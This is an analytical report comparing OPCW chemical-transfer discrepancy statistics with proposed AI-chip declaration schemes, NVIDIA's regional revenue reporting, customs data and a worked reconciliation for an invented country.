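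For the largest flows, rounding alone can exceed the tolerance. States round quantities to three significant figures, so 12,349 tonnes becomes 12,300 and 12,351 becomes 12,400. Unless OPCW staff allow for this, a real difference of 2 tonnes would appear as a discrepancy of 100 tonnes. Rounding cannot explain many cases, because total trade in Schedule 3 chemicals is only large enough for fewer than 60 flows of more than 10,000 tonnes.

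Small flows are the bigger worry. Suppose a country buys 29 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from each of ten suppliers and declares no imports. It has broken the rules by concealing 290 tonnes, because its national total is far above the 30-tonne threshold. But the comparison produces no discrepancy, because no single gap exceeds 30 tonnes. Any supplier whose total exports of the chemical exceed the threshold would still have to list the buyer as "<30". An analyst might notice several such entries for a country that declared nothing, but could not tell from them how much it had bought. An inspectorate for chips would do better to ask for exact numbers and apply its tolerance to the importing country's total as well as to each pair of states.

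### Seven in ten

The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) quotes the OPCW's count of discrepancies for 2019 and notes that earlier years had similar rates. The number rose to 613 for 2020 (OPCW, 2022), then fell to 592 for 2022 (OPCW, 2024) and 567 for 2023.

| Year of transfers | Declared transfers | Above the threshold | Discrepancies | Share of those above the threshold | States involved in discrepancies |
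|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2020 | 1,574 | 823 | 613 | 74% | 94 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The OPCW's report on 2025 should include the figures for 2024. It will probably come out in late November 2026, since the previous report came out on 27 November 2025, during the yearly conference of member states.

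In 2023, the match rate was 30% for transfers above the threshold. Including all 1,613 transfers raises it to 65%, but that figure is misleading. Half of the transfers were below the threshold and automatically counted as matches, because two amounts below the threshold can never differ by more than the threshold.

The count of 567 discrepancies also overstates the number of mistakes. Suppose five transfers take place and the exporter names the wrong destination for one of them. The OPCW would see six transfers, because the export to the wrong country and the import by the right one would look like separate trades. Two of the six would be one-sided reports, so one mistake in five transfers would produce a discrepancy rate of 33%.

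The published totals also do not separate one-sided reports from cases where both states reported but gave different amounts, or Schedule 2 from Schedule 3. The first distinction matters to a verifier because if most of the 567 were one-sided, that would suggest many governments do not know about trade crossing their borders, whereas mostly differing amounts would suggest they know about the trade but measure it badly.

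The OPCW seems to count discrepancies as they appear in the declarations, before governments have explained or corrected them. The nearest nuclear equivalent is therefore the IAEA's automatic match rate of 25% for foreign transfers, not the final 99% of the early 1980s. Initial agreement between declarations is similarly poor in both regimes. The OPCW does not publish a final match rate.

### Schedule 1: both governments give notice

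The exporting and importing states must each notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical, then declare the transfer in their annual reports. In 2023, both states notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers, and only the receiving state notified and declared the other. In 2022, both states reported 9 of the 10 transfers, and only the receiving state reported the remaining one.

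Along with advance notice, the small scale of the trade helps explain these better results. States may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only in small quantities and for a few purposes, such as medical research and testing protective equipment. At the end of 2024, only 24 states had declared facilities for them, with 28 facilities in total. Officials can follow each of the few transfers from these known laboratories, and they report transfers individually, so nobody has to add up a year's trade from dozens of companies.

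In 2020, both governments gave notice of all 19 transfers, but for four of them (21%) only one government included the transfer in its annual declaration. If the OPCW had relied on annual declarations, it would have had only one government's report of those four, but the notices showed that both governments had known about every transfer. It seems that even officials who deal with a handful of highly restricted shipments can leave one out when they compile their figures months later.

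A chip agreement could require similar notices for very large orders, but could hardly require them for every sale. The notices would catch omissions and provide a separate record of each of these orders, which yearly totals do not.

### Innocent causes

The OPCW's guidance on its reply form lists the usual causes of discrepancies and works through several with numbers. In one example, country A exports two Schedule 3 chemicals with similar names to country B and mixes them up. The figures are in tonnes:

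| Chemical | A's first figure | B's figure | Difference | A's corrected figure | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyldiethanolamine | 55 | 20 | +35 | 35 | +15 |
| Triethanolamine | 11, declared as "<30" | 32 | –21 | 31 | –1 |
| Both together | 66 | 52 | +14 | 66 | +14 |

Only the difference of 35 tonnes exceeds the tolerance, so the OPCW asks about that one. A checks its records and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were really triethanolamine. After the correction, neither difference exceeds 30 tonnes, and the OPCW no longer treats the case as a discrepancy.

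But the totals in the bottom row have not changed. A says it sent 66 tonnes of the two chemicals and B says it received 52, and moving 20 tonnes from one line to the other cannot account for the missing 14. A genuine explanation has closed the case, and the OPCW has no reason to pursue the remaining difference. That is tolerable for bulk chemicals, but a chip inspector should be more careful. If a vendor confused two models of accelerator, explaining the mix-up would close the case in the same way, and the remaining difference might be several thousand of the more powerful model.

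Mistakes in quantity can be much larger. Some officials enter litres as kilograms, or kilograms as tonnes. Others misread a figure such as 1,500, which means one and a half in countries that use a comma as the decimal mark. For mixtures, states should declare only the weight of the scheduled chemical, so 100 tonnes of a mixture containing 40% triethanolamine counts as 40 tonnes. If the exporter declares 40 tonnes and the importer declares the full 100, the discrepancy is 60 tonnes.

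A large shipment that is in transit at the new year can produce two discrepancies, because the exporter declares it in the first year and the importer declares it in the second. Regular trade is less affected. If country A sends country B 60 tonnes every month and one shipment is always at sea on New Year's Day, both countries will declare 720 tonnes a year. Irregular bulk orders cause the discrepancies, and chip purchases for new data centres are likely to be of that kind.

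Two governments' declarations can differ even when both follow the rules. Members agreed in 2000 that states need not declare mixtures containing 30% or less of a chemical in Schedule 3 or in part B of Schedule 2, but any state may set a stricter limit. In the OPCW's example, State A counts mixtures above 10% and State B counts only those above 30%. State A declares exports of 25.8 tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient, while State B declares imports of 21 tonnes. The difference of 4.8 tonnes could be a single delivery of 24 tonnes of a 20% mixture. Neither state has to amend its declaration, and unless one of them changes its law, the same trade will cause the same discrepancy next year.

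Two states' declarations can differ even when both use the same reporting threshold, if they apply it to each company rather than to the country's total trade. The OPCW describes a case in which state A declares exports of 1.2 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical and state B declares imports of 2.6 tonnes. Both require reports only from companies that trade a tonne or more. The gap could arise if three exporters in A sold 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 tonnes to one buyer in B. Only the largest seller would have to report its exports, while the buyer would report all 2.6 tonnes.

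The members' 2002 decision requires the national total, so A has under-reported. Yet the OPCW lists this among the causes that need no amendment, so A's declaration can stay at 1.2 tonnes even after everyone knows the true figure is higher. The OPCW would know why the two reports differ, but anyone who later added up A's declared exports would get too low a total. Chip rules that exempted small resellers from reporting would cause the same kind of error.

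Discrepancies can also arise when an exporter names a country that the goods only passed through. That country then appears to have an import it never made, while the real buyer has an import that no exporter declared. Goods can also move through a free port or free-trade zone without the government's knowledge. In both cases, the state at fault should amend its declaration once it finds the trade.

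One of the OPCW's examples concerns a mixture that has its own entry in the international registry of chemicals, separate from those of its two components. State A declares an export of 58 tonnes of the mixture. State B declares imports of 22.6 tonnes of one component and 35.4 tonnes of the other, which also total 58 tonnes. Comparing the declarations produces three discrepancies, one for each registry number, because each number appears in only one state's declaration. A server containing eight accelerators could cause a similar mismatch if the exporter counted servers and the importer counted chips.

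### From letter to amendment

Each letter from the OPCW contains a table of the discrepancies that involve the state receiving it. The handbook gives a specimen addressed to a fictional country, here called Y, about its trade in triethanolamine:

| Exporter | Exporter's figure | Importer | Importer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 tonnes | Y | 100 tonnes |
| Z | 40 tonnes | Y | None |

The OPCW advises Y's officials to check first that the table reproduces their own declaration correctly, and then to consider the discrepancies together, since one may explain another. Here Y has declared 80 tonnes too much from X and 40 too little from Z. Perhaps 40 of the 100 tonnes actually came from Z. Y's officials could check their own addition, compare their figures with customs and licensing records, and ask the importing company.

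Suppose the company confirms the mistake. The two states now agree about Z, but Y still declares 60 tonnes imported from X, while X declares only 20 tonnes exported to Y. The company checks again and finds that the 60 tonnes were a mixture, one third of it triethanolamine. Correcting the declaration to 20 tonnes removes the second discrepancy, so the two discrepancies came from separate errors by the same importer.

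X's officials could not have worked this out from their own letter, which would have shown the trade with Y but nothing about Z. If Y had not replied, they would have kept looking for 80 tonnes of exports that never happened. The OPCW therefore encourages the two states to talk to each other, though confidentiality makes this awkward. Officials must not name the other country in ordinary e-mail, so they refer to each discrepancy by a code.

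States can also exchange details through the OPCW's secure electronic system if they have registered for it. By 21 April 2026, only 69 states had registered (OPCW, 2026), just over a third of the membership.

Y reports its findings on a reply form, choosing a cause from a menu and entering the quantity it explains. What happens next depends on the cause:

| Cause chosen | What the OPCW does |
|---|---|
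| Drafting error, wrong chemical or wrong quantity | Amends the state's declaration with the new figure |
| Shipment across the year end | Deducts the quantity from the discrepancies in both years |
| Stricter national concentration limit, or a national weight limit | Requires no amendment |
| No declaration filed | Expects the state to send the missing declaration |
| Not identified | Treats the original figure as confirmed |
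| Other | May need an amendment, depending on the explanation |

A government that chooses a cause in the top row consents to the amendment, so it does not have to file a new declaration for that chemical. The form is sensible. IAEA members often gave inadequate replies to letters, and with a list of causes, officials can at least see what an adequate reply would contain.

A reply of "not identified" means that the state has checked its data and found neither an error nor an explanation. The reply is useful because a figure that a government has checked deserves more trust than one it has not, but it does not reduce the discrepancy. If X and Y both give this reply, they have confirmed two figures that cannot both be right unless they measure different things. The discrepancy then stays open, and the OPCW asks both states to consider more outreach to companies if some trade may have gone undeclared.

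The form for explaining a discrepancy requires a cause and a quantity, but the guidance does not mention attaching invoices or customs papers. Because the letter shows each state its partner's figure, a government that wanted to end the correspondence could change its own figure to match. Iraq appears to have done something similar with its growth media. The first declarations are reasonably independent, since both governments file them before seeing any letter, but agreement reached afterwards is weaker evidence. A chip inspectorate should keep the original figures and ask for documents before accepting a change.

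States have no firm deadline for resolving transfer discrepancies. In 2004 the OPCW's Executive Council urged states to answer questions about their declarations within 90 days, but according to the handbook, that target excludes transfer discrepancies because they involve a second state. The OPCW's annual reports give the total number of discrepancies for the year and note that staff continued to follow up with the states concerned, but they do not give the number resolved.

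### Two decisions on how to count

Members have tried to prevent discrepancies as well as resolve them. In October 2002 they settled the thresholds for imports and exports and agreed to apply them to national totals. They also agreed to include trade by individuals and trading companies, not just manufacturers.

In December 2008 they defined "import" and "export" as the physical movement of a chemical between places under the control of two states, excluding countries it only passes through. The importer names the country that dispatched the chemical, regardless of where it was made, and the exporter names the intended destination.

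The OPCW's rule is better for matching records than the one used in ordinary trade statistics. Under it, Mexico would list re-exported semiconductors as coming from the United States, and the two countries' records would agree. The rule also covers free ports, because they are under a state's control. Drafters of a chip agreement could copy it almost word for word.

Chip accounting rules should not copy the legal status of the 2008 guidelines, which are voluntary. Both decisions also leave governments free to choose how they collect their data. One country may ask its chemical companies, while another may rely on customs records or import licences, and each source has its own gaps. A government that uses customs data may also declare the country of origin that customs officers recorded, regardless of what the guidelines recommend.

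Between 2019 and 2023 the discrepancy rate fell only slightly, from 71.1% to 70.3%. Neither decision would be expected to change the rate in those years, because the 2019 figure would already reflect any benefit. The problem predates both decisions. The handbook calls the level of discrepancies "a long-standing issue" and cites a January 2001 OPCW paper on the causes.

The OPCW's counting method is probably part of the explanation. If the published figure is calculated before governments reply, resolving more cases would not lower it, and only better first declarations would. An amendment corrects last year's declared figure but does not change the national law, the customs database or the importing company's habits.

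Late and missing declarations also contribute to discrepancies. In 2024, 102 states filed annual declarations, 76 of them on time. Yet at least 124 states took part in Schedule 3 trade in 2023, so 22 or more had not filed. Some of these may have traded too little to be required to declare, but their partners' reports would still have had nothing to match. For the following year, 21 states with something to declare missed the deadline, according to the OPCW (2026).

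More punctual filing alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. The number of states filing on time rose from 66 in 2021 to 76 in 2024, with little effect on the rate.

The OPCW has recently given discrepancies more attention. It made them the first theme of a meeting with the chemical industry in October 2024 (OPCW, 2024), and officials from 128 states discussed good practice in resolving them at their annual meeting that November (OPCW, 2025). Governments had declared their 2023 trade by then, so any improvement would show only in later figures.

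### Traders, inspections and diversion

An unresolved discrepancy does not lead to a visit in the way that an unexplained equipment import can under the additional protocol. The OPCW routinely inspects chemical plants, but only at sites that states declare. States do not have to declare a site that only imports or exports Schedule 2 chemicals, and whether they have to declare a Schedule 3 site depends on its production. A trading company with an office and a rented warehouse is therefore outside routine inspection, even if its purchases caused the discrepancy. The OPCW has to rely on the trader's government to check the company's books.

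Inspectors can learn something about trade at the plants they visit, because states must declare how much of a Schedule 2 chemical each declared site imported and exported. In 2024 they visited 42 of the 229 Schedule 2 sites open to inspection and 10 of the 374 Schedule 3 sites (3%), although Schedule 3 chemicals accounted for 98% of the declared tonnage in 2023. Many chips pass through distributors and server manufacturers between the chip company and the data centre, so an inspectorate that could enter only data centres would have the same trouble finding out where a missing consignment went.

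The treaty allows a member to request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects any location in another member state. No member requested one in 2024. A request amounts to a public accusation, so a government would need a much stronger reason to make one than an odd figure for triethanolamine.

Only the exporter reports trade with the few countries outside the treaty. Members may not sell them Schedule 2 chemicals, apart from weak mixtures and consumer goods. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals if the buyer's government certifies who will use them and for what. Seven members declared such exports in 2023, to three countries. The exporting government keeps the certificates and does not have to send them to the OPCW, so the OPCW has only the exporter's figure for the quantity.

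The passages on transfer discrepancies in the OPCW's reports on 2021, 2023 and 2024 mention no case that led to a finding that chemicals had been diverted for weapons. Most discrepancies are probably innocent, since they can arise in many ordinary ways. But there is no count of the unexplained cases and no routine access to traders, so the absence of a finding is weak evidence that all of them are innocent.

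Syria's case shows that states do make false declarations under this treaty, and that exposing one takes much more work. In 2014, a dedicated OPCW team began questioning Syria's chemical weapons declaration. By the end of 2024, Syria had amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development sites and work on six chemical warfare agents. The OPCW attributes these amendments to the team's efforts to resolve gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration. After more than ten years, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were still open.

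## Chip declarations and the sales records available to check them, 2023 to 2026

Yearly declarations for AI chips, like those the OPCW collects for chemicals, have only been proposed in research papers and draft treaties, most of them from 2024 and 2025, so there is no match rate to report yet. But the proposals are specific enough to show which records an inspectorate would compare. The published accounts of NVIDIA, the largest vendor, also show how little an inspector could learn from ordinary sales figures about which country the chips are in.

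### Who would report, and in what unit

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. In one, inspectors at a declared data centre check the chips' identifiers against the declared inventory to test whether the declaration is correct. In another, governments test whether declarations are complete by searching customs data for imports of graphics processors far above what the declared facilities in a region need. The customs search resembles the IAEA's consistency analysis more than its transit matching.

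In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose locating chips once and then tracking them. States would report their chips and admit inspectors to count them, or inspectors would monitor the factories and follow the chips from there. Cameras would then show whether any chips left a declared site. They also list a chain of custody, in which firms document how components are transferred and stored, and factory inspections that include inventory audits.

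Under the scheme from Baker and colleagues, states declare their large clusters, but only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months is covered. A vendor's sales records would therefore include many smaller purchases that the scheme doesn't cover.

Two other papers would require companies to report. One of them, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would begin by giving each state-of-the-art chip a unique number. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a registry, and random audits would follow. Including resellers matters because a chip's first sale is often a poor guide to where it ends up.

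*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the system closest to the paired reports of the older regimes. Chipmakers would report their production volumes, destinations and sales. Inspectors would check those reports against factory output logs, customs and shipping papers, and purchase data from the largest cloud companies. A vendor's sale and a cloud company's purchase would then be two records of the same transaction. The paper's description of the registry sets no tolerance for differences and no deadline for explaining them, though these rules determined much of the OPCW's discrepancy rate.

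The most detailed text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Each state would file a register of its AI chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. States would also have to give a new Coalition Technical Body 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, even within one country, and wait for its approval. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving states would coordinate with the body on the route, custody and receipt.

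| Proposal | Who reports | Unit | Second source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | States | Chips at declared sites | Inspectors' counts, customs data |
| Scher and Thiergart | States, and firms in the supply chain | Chips and components | Inspections, factory audits |
| Baker and colleagues | States | Large clusters | Supplier information, as a supplement |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Producers, sellers and resellers | Transfers of numbered chips | Random audits |
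| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Chipmakers and their suppliers | Production volumes and sales | Factory logs, customs papers, buyers' data |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | States | Chips by type, quantity and serial number | Inspections, tracked sales |

### Problems in the draft treaty

The notice from both sides resembles the OPCW's procedure for Schedule 1 chemicals, which works well. But the OPCW had only 29 such transfers to track in 2023, while manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year. Even if most chips travel in large lots, the Coalition Technical Body would need software for the routine cases and, judging by the IAEA's experience, probably many clerks for the rest.

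The register also leaves out chips that a vendor's records would include. It covers only clusters with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that the draft uses as its unit of measurement. If 500 companies in a country each owned a separate cluster of 16 H100s, the vendor's records would show 8,000 chips that the state has no duty to register. The chemical regime has the same problem when governments apply a national threshold company by company.

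According to the draft's commentary, there would be few loose chips of this kind, which may be right, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft is inconsistent, though, about how closely anyone would track them. Article VI forbids states to sell or transfer AI chips unless the technical body authorises and tracks the transaction, but according to the notes to Article V, the draft does not go as far as registering and tracking every sale of a chip as powerful as an H100. The stricter version would be much better for a comparison with vendors' records, because an inspector could subtract the small holdings instead of guessing at them.

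The rule for scrapped chips is more careful. It counts broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body has overseen their destruction and received a certificate. Inspectors could never fully verify Iraq's claim that it had destroyed weapons in secret. Under this rule, a state that scrapped chips without a witness would have to keep them on its register.

### One sale, five countries

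NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to notes on a draft treaty published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of AI. Its records would therefore matter most to an inspector. But a seller's record may name several places without including the one where the chips are used.

Suppose NVIDIA sells 4,000 chips to a Taiwanese server maker. It sends the invoice to the server maker's finance office in Singapore and the chips to its factory in Mexico. The factory builds them into 500 servers and sends those to a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to an American cloud company.

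| Record | Country |
|---|---|
| Address on NVIDIA's invoice | Singapore |
| Headquarters of NVIDIA's customer | Taiwan |
| Address on NVIDIA's delivery papers | Mexico |
| Address on the server maker's delivery papers | Malaysia |
| Headquarters of the final owner | United States |

Malaysia should declare these 4,000 chips, but only the server maker's delivery papers show that they went there. The inspector will count the chips twice if he adds the server maker's sales to NVIDIA's. If the cloud company moves the servers to Indonesia a year later, no seller's record will show the move.

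NVIDIA's accounts give a real example of how much depends on the choice of address. For the year to January 2025 the company originally reported revenue by billing location, and Singapore came second only to the United States. In late 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which it considers a better picture of its revenue, and recalculated the earlier years. The older figures below come from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a page on a financial data website, and the newer ones from NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026):

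| Revenue in the year to January 2025, $ billion | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.26 | 77.48 |
| Singapore | 23.68 | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | 20.57 | 23.60 |
| China | 17.11 | 25.05 |
| Other | 7.88 | 4.37 |
| Total | 130.50 | 130.50 |

Singapore accounted for 18% of NVIDIA's revenue under the company's old reporting method. The new method assigns revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and Singapore's figure can be no more than $4.37 billion, the total from all customers headquartered outside the three countries NVIDIA lists. The change in method therefore cut the revenue attributed to Singapore by at least $19.3 billion and raised the figure for China by almost $8 billion, although no chips moved.

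Neither column shows how many chips reached Singapore. NVIDIA warns that the shipping location and the end customer's location may differ from the headquarters location. Sales to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would presumably count as Chinese revenue, and sales to an American company's data centre in China as American revenue.

NVIDIA earned $42.3 billion from customers headquartered in Taiwan in the year to January 2026, but it estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from them was for end customers in the United States and Europe. An inspector who treated the $42.3 billion as sales into Taiwan would wrongly accuse Taiwan of hiding chips that are in those two regions. The 76% figure shows that NVIDIA can trace much of its revenue past the first buyer, but it is an estimate and combines the two regions instead of listing each country separately.

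NVIDIA also sells heavily through other companies. Its direct customers include distributors, server makers and system integrators as well as cloud companies, and two direct customers accounted for 36% of its revenue in the year to January 2026. An inspectorate could learn a great deal by also examining those two customers' books. The companies that buy from NVIDIA's direct customers may be harder to cover, particularly small resellers.

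Nobody could convert NVIDIA's revenue into a count of chips without the company's internal records. Of the $215.9 billion it took in that year, $162.4 billion came from data-centre computing products, and the rest came from networking equipment, gaming and other lines. Even the $162.4 billion combines sales of different models at different prices.

### What customs records could add

Customs declarations offer a separate check because they come from companies other than the vendor and two governments record the same shipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes letting inspectors see the shipping papers. Published trade statistics are easier to get but much less useful.

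Trade codes were not designed to track AI chips, which makes declarations harder to check. The international code for processors and controllers, 8542.31, covers chips for phones and cars as well as data centres, and finished servers fall under the codes for computers. The same accelerators can therefore cross one border as electronic components and the next as part of a computer.

Published figures also tend to give monetary values, while an inspector wants unit counts. The OECD found a $10.2 billion gap between American and Mexican semiconductor figures for 2024 and traced it to re-exports. That sum would buy over 320,000 H100s at the draft treaty's 2025 price of about $31,000 each, but the gap covers semiconductors of every kind and is not evidence that any H100s are missing.

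Re-exports would cause similar trouble in Southeast Asia. Imagine that a Taiwanese company sells 500 servers, each with eight accelerators, to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them on to Malaysia:

| Country | What its customs statistics show |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 500 servers exported to Singapore |
| Singapore | 500 servers imported from Taiwan, then re-exported to Malaysia |
| Malaysia | 500 servers imported from Taiwan, the country of origin |

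Malaysia's import has no matching export in Taiwan's figures. If Singapore did not publish its re-exports, it would also seem to have kept 4,000 accelerators. An inspector with the shipping papers could resolve the discrepancy in an afternoon.

Converting the value into a chip count adds another error. At $31,250 each, the 4,000 accelerators are worth $125 million. If Malaysian customs record the servers at $150 million because they include other parts and the distributor's margin, an inspector who divides by the chip price will expect 4,800 accelerators and wrongly conclude that 800 are missing.

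Wasil and colleagues are right that a sudden surge in imports could still be a useful warning. Even if customs codes are rough, a country that declares two small data centres and imports several billion dollars' worth of servers would need to explain the difference. They also note that a state could avoid the check by making its own chips or using older ones. For sensitive goods, they suggest using Blue Lantern as a model. This US programme checks the buyers of American arms before and after shipment. Unlike a customs form, a visit after shipment can settle whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be.

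### How small a gap matters

Smuggled chips would make up part of any gap. Chips smuggled before an agreement began would be missing from the records from the first day, even if the records looked honest. Scher and Thiergart say that their inspection approach depends on preventing smuggling. The notes at If Anyone Builds It suggest that governments could ban the manufacture of new AI chips if they could neither prevent smuggling nor monitor production.

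How accurate the comparison must be depends on what a state could do with the chips it hid. The draft treaty prohibits training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. By its own estimate, 16 H100s running at a realistic but optimistic rate would need two years to reach that limit. In 2024, according to Wasil and colleagues, the most powerful AI systems had taken about 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, the times are as follows:

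| Undeclared H100s | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Finding the data centre by other means, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | Quite difficult |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Probably fairly easy |

Chips scattered across many sites would take longer than these times because they would work together less efficiently. But Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several groups of, say, 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so hiding the chips in separate places is not much of an obstacle.

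The last column suggests that sales records would be most valuable for finding data centres with about 1,000 H100s. Intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000 from its power use and physical footprint, and may not need a vendor's help. They may well need that help to find one with 1,000, which is enough to exceed the draft's limit in under two weeks. To be useful, a comparison of declarations with sales records would therefore have to reveal about 1,000 missing chips.

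Financial accounts cannot reveal a discrepancy as small as 1,000 chips. One per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre computing revenue for the year to January 2026 is $1.6 billion, enough for about 52,000 H100s at the 2025 price. A percentage tolerance would cause the same problem even with exact unit counts. If 1,000 chips were missing from a country with 20,000, the 5% gap would stand out, but in a country with a million the gap would be 0.1%, which could easily be clerical error. A fixed tolerance like the OPCW's would treat 1,000 hidden chips the same in every country, but large countries would have many more honest discrepancies to explain.

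Serial numbers would make this manageable, because an inspector could ask the vendor who bought the missing 1,000.

### What the older regimes never had

Very few companies make AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to the notes at If Anyone Builds It. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. The world's supplies of triethanolamine and artillery do not come from so few companies.

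With so few producers, an inspectorate could calculate how many chips have ever been made. That number should equal the chips that all states declare, plus those in warehouses, in transit and certified as destroyed. This check would help detect transfers that neither side reports, which are the main gap in paired reports. If two governments agreed to leave 20,000 chips out of their declarations, the chips accounted for would be 20,000 fewer than the chips made. The shortfall would not show where the chips had gone, so the inspectorate would still need the sales records to trace them.

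Memory makers could provide a second count of chip production. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. If a chip company reported making a million H100s but memory makers had supplied it with enough for 1.1 million, it would have to account for the extra memory, which might be in spare stock, faulty parts or undeclared chips. In conventional arms reporting, manufacturers' delivery figures have sometimes revealed a government's error, but only when a company chose to publish them.

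The world total would miss chips made in a state's own factories outside the agreement, much as supplier records missed the missiles Iraq built itself. Factory inspections could help if the state admitted inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a factory's floor area and number of printing machines to estimate the most chips it could produce. That estimate would expose a wildly false declaration, but it could not confirm an honest one because a factory can run below capacity.

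AI chips are also easier to count than most of what earlier inspectors tracked. Chips do not evaporate or leak, and two people who count the same rack should get the same number, while two laboratories weighing the same uranium may get different weights. The people counting chips have to agree on the unit, since a register in H100-equivalents could match a delivery in computing capacity but not in the number of chips.

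The stock of AI chips also turns over quickly. The notes at If Anyone Builds It give the chips a useful life of only a few years, and sales have grown so fast that most spending on them is recent. Over the three years to January 2026, NVIDIA earned $303.5 billion from data-centre computing products, 87% of it in the last two years. An inspectorate could therefore check most of a national stock without the decades of records that a nuclear inventory may require.

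Small differences between the dates covered by a declaration and by sales records can amount to large numbers of chips. NVIDIA's financial year ended on 25 January 2026. If a state declared its stock as of 31 December 2025 and the inspector used the company's annual totals, the comparison would include 25 extra days of sales. At the year's average rate, worldwide sales over those days came to about $11 billion, enough to buy more than 350,000 H100s at the 2025 price. The draft treaty's 90-day updates would not solve this unless vendors reported sales up to the same dates.

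In chip accounting, a company would take the place of the exporting state, which is the largest difference from nonproliferation regimes. A state reporting to the OPCW could not redefine "import" halfway through the year, but NVIDIA could change how it sorted $130 billion of sales without consulting any government. An agreement would therefore also have to set reporting terms for vendors, including the date, delivery address and serial numbers for each sale.

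Governments that license chip exports already have some of the leverage to impose such terms. In February 2026 the United States granted NVIDIA a licence to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific customers in China, provided the chips are first inspected in the United States. That inspection would be a good time to record serial numbers for a register, but it would produce only the exporter's half of the comparison. When NVIDIA reported on the licence, it did not yet know whether China would let the chips in.

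## A worked reconciliation of vendor sales with a national chip declaration

Suppose a chip agreement is in force, and vendors must report deliveries by address, up to the same closing date as the state's declaration. That would remove the worst problems with NVIDIA's published figures. An inspector would still have to combine many companies' records into one number and decide what a gap between that number and the declaration means. The quantities, percentages and deadlines in the examples below are invented, except where a named source supplies them.

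### The balance equation

The inspector first works out how many chips the country should have:

expected stock = opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − retirements − losses

Retirements are chips that their owners have scrapped, and losses include theft and fire. The inspector then subtracts the declared stock from the expected stock. A positive result means chips are missing from the declaration. A negative result means the state has declared more chips than the records explain, perhaps because the inspector missed a vendor.

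The IAEA uses the same arithmetic for nuclear material and calls the result "material unaccounted for". It expects a nonzero result for bulk material, such as uranium powder, because every measurement contains some error. The expected uncertainty is 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant and 25% at a separate waste store. For countable items, the result should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem to investigate. Chips are countable, so a chip inspector can't attribute a gap to measurement error, although clerical errors remain possible.

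### From a gap of 20,000 to a residual of 4,000

Norland, an invented country, has no chip factories. The agreement covers a chip that went on sale on 1 January, so Norland's opening stock is zero. At the end of the year, vendors report delivering 200,000 of these chips to Norland, and Norland declares 180,000.

The inspector asks both sides for documents, and these explain 16,000 of the missing 20,000:

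| Entry (all figures invented) | Chips | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' deliveries | 200,000 | |
| In transit on 31 December | −6,000 | Carriers' papers, then Norland's next declaration |
| Re-exported | −5,000 | The receiving country's declaration |
| Retired | −2,000 | A witness to the destruction |
| **Expected stock** | **187,000** | |
| Norland's declaration | 180,000 | |
| Chips missed by counting boards | +3,000 | A count at the data centres |
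| **Corrected declaration** | **183,000** | |
| **Residual** | **4,000** | |

The vendors' figures include the chips in transit because a vendor records a delivery when it hands the goods to the carrier. The counting error arose because Norland counted the 3,000 boards in its data centres, which carry two chips each, while the vendors counted the 6,000 chips.

The counting error is a mistake in the declaration, while the other three explanations change the expected stock. An inspector who ignored this distinction and subtracted 16,000 from 20,000 would get the same residual, but would start next year's balance from 180,000 chips instead of 183,000.

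The residual is only 2% of the vendors' deliveries, but if the chips are as fast as H100s, 4,000 of them could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about three days.

The residual of 4,000 also depends on accepting every explanation. Retirements are the easiest to invent, because nobody else has to report receiving a scrapped chip. If Norland had claimed 6,000 retirements instead of 2,000, the residual would have been zero. The IAEA calls entries that can be used this way "MUF tuners" (MUF stands for material unaccounted for), and its examples include unverified discards. An inspector who rejected Norland's undocumented retirements would report a residual of up to 6,000, so publishing a range of 4,000 to 6,000 would be more honest than publishing the single figure.

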